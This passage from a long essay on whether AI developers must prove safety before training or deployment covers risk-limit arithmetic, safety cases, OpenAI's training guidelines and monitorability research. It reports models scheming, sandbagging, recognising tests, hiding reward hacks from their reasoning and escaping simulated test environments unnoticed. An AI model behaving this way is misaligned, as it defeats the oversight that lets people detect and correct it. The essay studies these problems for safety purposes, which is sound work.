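A small calculation shows how the burden depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of going ahead if the system is safe, *H* the harm if it is not, and *p* the chance that it is not. The expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected harm is *pH*. Compared with never going ahead, proceeding is worthwhile only while

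*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the highest acceptable chance of harm is 50 percent, and a company could reasonably proceed on a hunch. If the harm would be a thousand times larger, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. In that case, a developer that starts with a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous would need tests that catch more than 99 percent of dangerous models for a clean result to justify proceeding.

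We can also start with a risk limit and use the formula to find the ratio of harm to benefit it implies. *Affirmative safety* offers one in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the risk of losing control of AI, which is the break-even point if losing control would be about 100,000 times as bad as success would be good. Anyone who finds this limit too strict or too lax can say whether they would change the estimate of the harm or of the benefit.

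So far, the only loss from refusing has been the forgone *B*. If refusing also means the deaths of people the system would have saved, and *D* is the value of those lives, the limit rises to (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *H*). With *D* nine times *B* and *H* still a thousand times *B*, it goes from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Including the same lives in both *B* and *D* would overstate the case for haste by counting them twice.

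The limit falls instead if the benefits are only postponed. Suppose that a year's wait loses 5 percent of the benefit and makes the system completely safe. Going ahead immediately then gains only that 5 percent, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.05*B*/(*B* + *H*), or about one in 20,000. Complete safety is a generous assumption, but with these stakes the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.005 percentage points. If nobody learns anything during the wait and the company then goes ahead, it loses 5 percent of the benefit without making the system any safer.

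The philosopher Nick Bostrom chooses very different values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The benefit (*B*) is then 1,360 extra years per person, and the harm (*H*) is 40 lost years. Under the same formula, *B*/(*B* + *H*), immediate launch beats never launching at any risk of annihilation below 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

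Bostrom's 97 percent figure often shocks people, but it comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Once he allows for delay, most of his scenarios favour waiting for months or a few years when the starting risk is substantial. In his version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and later if they go badly. Like a conditional halt, this policy responds to evidence, but the deaths that mount during the wait eventually outweigh doubts about safety, and Bostrom accepts launching a system whose remaining risk is still considerable.

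In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, as Bostrom himself says, and leaves out future generations. Including everyone who might otherwise be born makes *H* so large that the acceptable risk falls far below 0.1 percent. The dispute over whether the acceptable risk is 97 percent or almost zero is therefore mostly about whose lives to count, and safety testing would not resolve it. Häggström adds that most people would reject a gamble like Bostrom's if asked, and that nobody should take it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

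Even on Bostrom's terms, though, a halt can be justified. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, or about 0.75 percent of those now alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay must lower the chance that everyone dies by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10 percent should consider that a fairly modest amount to expect from a year of safety research. If the initial risk is only half a percent, a year's delay would not be justified by this measure, even if it eliminated the risk.

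We do not know how much a year of safety research would achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model in which a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. A policy that shifts most of the effort to safety first, while delaying each new level of capability by no more than a year, reduces it to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value of the service for two years, and 13 percent of its value over five years. The scenario takes its main inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, so the reduction illustrates what productive research could do and is not a forecast. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, and that if it provides too little, no policy can keep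 both the risk and the delay within bounds.

### The costs of refusing

The people harmed by a refusal are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, there are patients to interview and officials to blame, but if it holds back a good one, patients die of their disease and few of their families ever hear of the drug. Critics of nuclear licensing similarly argue that coal plants ran in place of reactors that nobody built, and killed people through air pollution without any single event to investigate. Officials who will be blamed for approving something dangerous, but not for refusing something beneficial, have a reason to refuse too often.

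In the discussion of Wasil's post, one commenter suggested aviation as a better model than the FDA, which had a history of keeping out medicines that were fairly safe and highly effective. Another replied that excessive caution about aircraft mostly costs money, while excessive caution about medicines leads to deaths, and that AI regulators would be in the same position as medicine regulators. This seems right if advanced AI can do much for medicine, as both Bostrom and Amodei expect. Even if AI regulators copied the aviation regulator's procedures, they would still have to weigh the harm from delaying a useful system against the harm from allowing an unsafe one.

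The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for a technology that moves as fast as AI, and says the industry has no clear public standard for when a model is safe or dangerous. The second criticism applies fully to a conditional halt, because an official could keep a developer waiting indefinitely if the developer does not know what it must prove. It is also a reason to write the standard down before anyone enforces it.

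A refusal can also keep people from learning about a technology's dangers. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of regulation, distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover the dangers as they expand the technology's use. Waiting delays the benefits, but expanding use may spread a harm that nobody can then reverse. In the study's model, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This supports limiting the pace of growth where small steps reveal danger in time to turn back, but less so for a system that behaves well at every small step and fails only once it is powerful enough to do permanent damage.

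Aguirre accepts that under his plan "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases." He thinks the delay is worth it because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime, who are central to Bostrom's case. Aguirre's better answer is that a halt on the most capable general systems would leave most useful AI alone. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The more medical progress can come from such tools, the fewer people would die because of a halt on frontier models.

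## Safety cases: how a developer would argue that a system is safe enough

A developer that has the burden of proof needs to set out its evidence in a form that a judge can check. In several dangerous industries, companies do this in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". It must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, and applies only to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model that only the developer's staff can use therefore does not cover selling the same model to the public.

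*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case, unlike other safety paperwork, has to show that the system is safe enough. A developer cannot satisfy the reviewer just by following good procedures or running the best available tests. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which is the same starting point as a conditional halt.

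### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is structured like a tree, with the claim that the developer wants the judge to accept at the top. The sub-claims below it, if all true, make the top claim true. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result. Engineers often draw the tree in a standard notation, such as Goal Structuring Notation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

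Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sub-claims are that the model lacks various dangerous abilities, and the evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, and a forecast of how much the model would improve with better tools. The case also lists its assumptions, including a margin for a year of improvements in the prompts and software that people use with the model. The developer must write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. The sketch is an illustration, and it is hard to see how test results and expert opinion could support a figure as small as one in ten million.

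A safety case also needs an argument for why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticise a published template in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot guide laboratory work because it scored only 20 percent on a test of laboratory skill. A critic might refute the claim by getting the model to guide a real experiment, or discredit the evidence by finding that the grading software marked right answers wrong. The score could also be accurate but fail to support the claim if the model answered badly on purpose. A reviewer could easily miss that possibility, since every number in the document would be correct.

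A safety case can be rather weak even when the developer has strong evidence for every sub-claim, because small doubts add up. If an argument needs five independent sub-claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 77 percent chance of holding. Without independence, the figure could be as low as 75 percent if the sub-claims tend to fail separately, or as high as 95 percent if they tend to fail together.

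### From reactors to aircraft

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In most dangerous industries at the time, companies showed that their equipment was safe by following detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage companies to think through the dangers of their own systems.

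A safety case has also worked as a conditional halt in nuclear power. In March 2018 the energy company EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for inspection, and found more cracks in its graphite core than the existing safety case allowed for. The reactor stayed off until August 2020, when the regulator accepted a revised case for a limited further period of operation. Nobody had shown that the reactor was dangerous, but EDF lost more than two years of output because it could not yet show that the reactor was safe with that many cracks.

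The North Sea oil industry adopted safety cases after an accident on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Workers started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve, and gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could withstand an oil fire but not an explosion, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping for a time into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the operator had taken a superficial approach to the risk of a major accident. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations passed in 1992 made this compulsory. No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since. Safety cases are only part of the reason, because the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and made operators fit emergency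 valves to their pipelines.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. This danger had been present in the design for decades, and the Nimrod's safety case, completed only the year before, should have identified it.

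Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and that the work became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Anyone who checked only for the right documents and signatures would have missed these failures.

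Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Better evidence may never become available, because major accidents are rare and a country that introduces safety cases usually changes other rules at the same time.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. Even honest people tend to notice evidence that supports the conclusion they set out to show and explain away the rest. Leveson proposed that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm, then remove or control them.

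Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar criticism of safety cases for AI. He thinks they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety". Buhl and colleagues add that a written argument makes a risk assessment easier to challenge, because outsiders can see which steps it depends on. A company that never writes down its reasoning is just as prone to wishful thinking, and outsiders can't point out its mistakes.

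The usual remedies give somebody the job of disagreeing. A reviewer from another organisation can examine the case, though the Nimrod shows that this helps only if the reviewer actually reads it. The developer can list the known defeaters beside each step and say how it answered each one. A critic can also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper on safety cases for AI, suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but not a reason to stop a critic from writing one to check the developer's argument.

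### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can make three main kinds of argument for an AI system's safety: that the model is unable to cause the harm in question, that safeguards would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024, and its researchers have sketched arguments of all three kinds.

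An inability argument is the simplest kind. If a model cannot find and exploit security flaws even when skilled testers help it, the developer does not need to know what the model would choose to do. The institute's researchers wrote a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, in which the developer breaks the danger into specific routes to harm and tests the model on tasks that stand in for them. The argument also holds up fairly well if somebody steals the weights, unless the thief can train the model further. However, it stops working as models improve.

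Under a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and tries to show that outside measures would stop it. For misuse, these measures might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what it reads and writes, and banning suspicious users. For misalignment, they include containing the model and monitoring its actions, an approach that Clymer and colleagues call control. The institute's sketch of a control case concerns AI agents that might smuggle sensitive data out of a company. A team of researchers builds models that try to do this, and the developer measures how often its safeguards catch them. The argument depends on the team attacking at least as well as a misaligned model would, and on the safeguards working as well in ordinary use as in the test.

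The third option is to argue that a model would behave well even if it had the ability and the opportunity to cause harm. This requires evidence about the model's goals. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, since a misaligned model may recognise a test. Researchers at the institute have sketched an argument based on debate, a training method in which copies of a model argue against each other before a judge. The developer would have to show that the model has become good at debating, that success at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the work it is given can tolerate occasional errors. How to show that success at debate makes a model mostly honest is still a research problem. Clymer and colleagues describe one further type of argument, in which the developer defers to the judgement of AI advisers after first making a convincing case that those advisers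 can be trusted.

Real safety cases are likely to combine these arguments. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on the inability argument for the models of 2024, and to need the other arguments once models became much more dangerous.

### A worked case: could a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model for a year while keeping the weights on its own computers. It has to show that the model cannot help a novice, meaning someone with no training in biology, make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. "Cannot help" can't be tested without a number, so the developer might have to show that using the model raises a determined novice's chance of success by less than one percentage point. It could break this top claim into five sub-claims, all of which must be true.

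| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the realistic ways in which a novice could use the model to make a weapon | A list drawn up by biosecurity specialists and checked by outsiders | A realistic route missing from the list |
| On those routes, novices with the model do hardly better than novices without it | A trial comparing two groups on harmless laboratory tasks | Better results with the model, or a trial too small to tell |
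| The harmless tasks are no harder than the real work | A stage-by-stage comparison by specialists | A stage of the real work that turns out to be easier than its stand-in |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Testers removed its refusals, gave it good tools and looked for deliberate failure | Much better results from later users, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| The model will not become much more helpful within the year | A margin for better tools, and new tests if improvements use it up | A new tool or further training that exceeds the margin |

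The trial looks like the most solid part of this case. Suppose that 40 novices work with the model, 40 work with only a search engine, and nobody in either group completes the tasks. If the model actually enabled one novice in twenty to succeed, a group of 40 would still have no successes 13 percent of the time. When nobody out of *n* people succeeds, the highest success rate that is compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

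1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 40 people, that is about 7 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 people in the group with the model, and all of them would have to fail.

Now suppose that six of the 40 novices with the model succeed, and one of the 40 without it. If the model made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 5.4 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A company could truthfully report that it found no significant effect, but an inconclusive trial can't support a safety case any more than a bad result can. The developer has to show that the model gives very little help, and the best estimate from this trial is that it raises the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points.

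Even after a successful trial, the developer would have a lot left to prove. If one determined novice made an attempt every ten years, and the model raised that person's chance of success by one percentage point, the chance of an attack each year would rise by one in 1,000. That increase is 10,000 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. To meet the limit, the developer would have to argue that other obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, make success far less likely, but the evidence about those obstacles is poor.

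The claim about the model's full ability is probably the hardest to support. If the model is performing below that ability, recruiting more novices does not help, because everyone in the trial is using the same model. The developer needs separate evidence that it would have noticed the underperformance.

If any of the five sub-claims fails, the developer can no longer rely on the conclusion. It can gather better evidence, change the model, or switch to a safeguards argument. A safeguards argument has its own sub-claims, for example that filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff would notice an attacker who got past them. The developers that could not rule out in 2025 that their models could help with biological weapons relied on safeguards in this way.

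### What AI safety cases have left out

Almost all the evidence in that worked case comes from tests on a finished model. Feakins and colleagues consider this the main weakness of AI safety cases so far. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system, and update it until the system is retired. An airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. Much of the work on AI, by contrast, treats a model as safe if final tests find nothing wrong. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on the decision to deploy a model for a set period, although they say their method could be adapted to decisions about training.

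For biological weapons, a longer safety case would start with the training data. Feakins and colleagues argue that a model acquires dangerous knowledge in pre-training, and that a developer cannot remove all of it because there is too much data to check. Later training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but only imperfectly, so the developer adds another safeguard to reduce the remaining risk. The developer records each step and then decides openly whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the precautions. A hazard log, which lists each danger and who is dealing with it, makes it harder to lose track of unfinished work of the kind that made the Nimrod case fail.

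AI developers also have no agreed definition of the harm they must prevent. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who should decide. Standards settle many such questions for carmakers, but AI has no equivalent standards yet.

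Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how much risk to accept. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop adding precautions once the cost of another one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle would help with AI, where even a negligible chance of human extinction might seem infinitely bad. But if the harm were infinite, no precaution would ever be disproportionate, so the principle works only after somebody has given the catastrophe a finite weight. It also allows a very dangerous activity if nothing practical would make it safer, which is why British regulators combine it with upper limits on risk, such as a one in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public.

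Feakins and colleagues are right that an argument based only on final tests is fragile, and starting the safety case earlier matters even more if the rule is meant to stop training. However, the comparison with aircraft only works if developers know which design decisions make a model safer, and AI developers mostly don't. Recording every decision would therefore make their reasoning easier to inspect without necessarily making the conclusion much more certain. The York researchers also object to the UK institute researchers' proposal for a separate pre-training safety case, because it would split up a process whose parts affect one another. But a company that needs permission to start training needs a safety case at that point, and it can extend the same one at each later stage.

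### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026

When OpenAI published guidelines for making this kind of argument about training, it was already holding back its largest planned training run to gather more evidence of alignment. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and asks for structured safety documentation in the meantime. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of the procedure in the press.

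Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team writes down why the run is safe. The document must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors what it does. The training work includes finding and fixing tasks in which a model could score well by cheating, and checking whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

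Another team member then writes a dissenting report on any flaws in the argument, with an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This resembles the remedies for confirmation bias, since one person has to look for reasons the run might be unsafe.

The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5 percent of the time. If all three relied on the same summary, the chance could be as low as 50 percent. The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company counts both in their performance reviews.

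Once under way, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Doing nothing therefore stops training, as it would under a conditional halt. But the run can continue if an employee acknowledges an alert and wrongly dismisses it.

The guidelines also require OpenAI to have a plan for halting all affected runs if somebody finds a problem that might undo the safety case, such as a new security flaw. If serious misalignment occurs, researchers must investigate its causes, and OpenAI must tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings afterwards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace everything it used a misaligned model for. The model's faults could have spread to other models if, for example, it had graded them or written their training data.

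These steps come close to a conditional halt on reinforcement learning, though they don't cover pre-training, and OpenAI judges the safety of its own systems. The detailed account by 卜 mentions no risk threshold, so the reviewers seem free to decide how much danger is acceptable and how much evidence is enough. The company also sets the deadline for answering an alert and decides which alerts are high priority. Internal overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it, but the vetoes that 卜 describes belong to the company's senior leaders. OpenAI can also rewrite the guidelines and says it expects them to change.

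Much therefore depends on whether people inside the company feel able to object and whether anyone listens. Months before the July attack, two employees e-mailed executives to warn them about weak security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The September guidelines would at least have required a written reply to a dissenting report with the same warning.

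David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that more rules would solve the problem. He resigned and wrote in early October that the company rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

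The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, which is partly about their contacts with people outside the company. They say those contacts were within the scope of their jobs. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who now has to write a dissenting report may be afraid to be frank. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to reaffirm publicly that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company.

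## Whether anyone can make the demonstration today

Whether a developer can show that its system is safe enough depends first on the risk threshold it has to meet. Evidence might show that a model has less than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but fall far short of showing that the chance is below one in a million.

### Setting the limit

The most exact limit is a probability, such as the one in ten million chance per year that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch. A number lets outsiders compare companies and check the arithmetic, but the rule must also specify what period the limit covers and how many companies share it. A risk of 0.25 percent a year adds up to about 2.5 percent over ten years. If four companies each run that risk independently, their combined risk is about 1 percent a year.

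Developers also cannot confirm very small probabilities by observation. By the rule of thumb that applied to the laboratory trial, a developer would need about 30 million years without a disaster to support a figure of one in ten million. The estimate therefore depends partly on what the person making it believed beforehand. Suppose one reviewer starts out thinking that a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, another starts at 20 percent, and both then see evidence that favours safety by 12 to 1. The first ends up at 0.17 percent and the second at 2 percent. If the limit is 0.25 percent, the first approves the model and the second refuses it, though neither has made a mistake.

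A rule can instead require that a system cause no significant increase in a risk that people already face. This works well for harms with a known background rate, such as accidental deaths near a nuclear plant. For AI, someone has to decide which risks count as existing. If they include the risk from similar models that rivals have already released, a company answers only for the risk it adds, called its marginal risk, and almost any release would pass. The baseline also rises with each release, so if each may add 5 percent to the existing risk, ten in a row can raise it by 63 percent without any company breaking the rule.

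Some rules might ask only for a strong argument that the risk is low, and let reviewers decide what counts as strong. Reviewers can then consider evidence that is hard to quantify, such as how a company handled its last accident. But the developer can't know in advance what it must prove, and a reviewer who wants to approve a system never has to say how much risk they are accepting. Requiring reviewers to write down the probability of harm they are accepting would make the standard less vague, though they would still disagree about the number.

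### Greenblatt's forecast

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, argued that companies were unlikely to make a convincing safety case for very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He meant systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually any remote work. The standard he considered was a risk of less than 0.25 percent, over the company's whole lifetime, of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thought companies that built such systems within four years would have less than a 20 percent chance of meeting that standard.

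Greenblatt chose 0.25 percent by weighing the danger of going ahead against the lives lost by waiting, since roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. He called his 0.25 percent a guess and had some sympathy for 1 percent.

One obstacle was that a company would have to protect its model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

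The other main obstacle was scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. Evidence against scheming could come from a model's design, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and the model's own behaviour. Greenblatt thought that even if all of this evidence looked quite favourable, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3 percent, and he saw only about a 15 percent chance that the evidence would turn out that well.

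A company could also accept that its model might be scheming and rely on containment and monitoring. Greenblatt saw a 40 percent chance that the company could not reduce the risk tenfold this way at a cost it could bear, and a 25 percent chance that it could not reduce the risk even fourfold. Earlier AI systems could help with the research, and he estimated optimistically that they might add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first need to show they were not sabotaging the work.

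### The arithmetic of a 0.25 percent limit

Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence required. It works with odds, and divides the odds that a model is scheming by the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is honest than if it is scheming. A 3 percent chance is odds of 3 to 97, and a 0.25 percent chance is odds of 0.25 to 99.75. The required ratio is therefore

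(3/97) ÷ (0.25/99.75) ≈ 12.3.

Greenblatt's own figure was 13 to 1, which would bring the chance down to about 0.24 percent. The difference is too small to matter. His starting point and his limit matter much more, as the required ratios show:

| Chance of scheming before the evidence | To reach 0.25% | To reach 1% | To reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Already below |
| 10% | 44 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
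| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The calculation assumes that a scheming model always causes a catastrophe and that nothing else does. If only half of scheming models would cause one, a ratio of about 6 to 1 is enough. If instead stolen weights and other dangers account for half of the permitted risk, the required ratio rises to about 25 to 1.

If harmless models always pass, tests must catch 92 percent of scheming models for a clean result to be 12.3 times as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. Safeguards have to meet almost the same standard, preventing eleven out of every twelve catastrophes to bring a 3 percent risk down to 0.25 percent.

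Events in 2026 have mostly made Greenblatt's favourable scenario harder to believe. He imagined that models' behaviour would look reassuring, but agents from several companies have since attacked real systems during tests. This is much better evidence that developers cannot yet rely on their models to stay within bounds than it is of scheming. It is poor evidence of scheming because an agent pursuing its task too aggressively might have done the same. The July attack also reached hundreds of secrets inside OpenAI, so the company's security was far from able to withstand a major government.

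Greenblatt's assumption about timing also looks reasonable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. However, Greenblatt's observation that few companies had officially said it might ever be good to slow down for safety is out of date. By late 2026, the heads of several companies had called for a slowdown for safety, and OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run.

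### Why monitoring now gives weaker evidence

Much of the evidence about what a model is trying to do comes from its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts or answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a common arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and can step in before the other does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

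Reading a model's reasoning can expose a bad plan before the model carries it out, which a test of behaviour alone cannot do. But it only helps if the model needs to write the plan down. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, that such methods might stop working as AI advanced. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed this up in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* with results from tests of new models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

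In one experiment, the institute's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model they had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The ratings are estimates, but a different set of tasks gave similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers who made this estimate had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

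Written reasoning is also less useful if a model can choose what to reveal in it. In March 2026 OpenAI still considered this a minor problem, judging by the title of its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By December AISI had found that recent models could control their reasoning better when told to, though they still had trouble sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The tests could not show how often models control their reasoning without being told to.

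When AISI's testers told models to escape from simulated test environments, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest one unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. Counting those runs as failures would lower the rate to about 16 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to a safety case, because a model pursuing its own aims would have no reason to refuse. Protection that fails 45 percent of the time cuts the risk roughly in half, whereas Greenblatt's arithmetic requires a twelvefold reduction. Real safeguards should do better than a deliberately weak environment with a monitor that could not read the model's reasoning, but a developer would have to measure how much better. Newer models also did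 not always escape more often, since the newest one AISI tested, from a developer it did not name, had a rate of 32 percent.

OpenAI's researchers have linked the decline to the ways developers improve their models. Their *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models whose base versions were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026),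 in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures.

If the link holds, a developer can't assume that monitoring which worked on one model will work on the next, because the improvements that make the next model worth building also weaken monitoring. Feakins and colleagues therefore suggest that managers consider the danger before anyone builds a design that performs better but makes reasoning harder to read.

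Some training choices make models less likely to disclose reward hacks in their reasoning. Google DeepMind analysed a training run in which the scoring put pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon. The model left 11.2 percent of its reward hacks unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The comparison is evidence that the pressure caused the change, although the result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

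Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This training improved monitoring in all three models tested, but researchers had deliberately made those models' reasoning less revealing, in different ways. The method may work less well on a frontier model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

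After Astra's release, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The evidence is therefore consistent with monitors catching many failures, but it does not support a confident claim that they would catch 92 percent of scheming models.

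### Models that recognise a test

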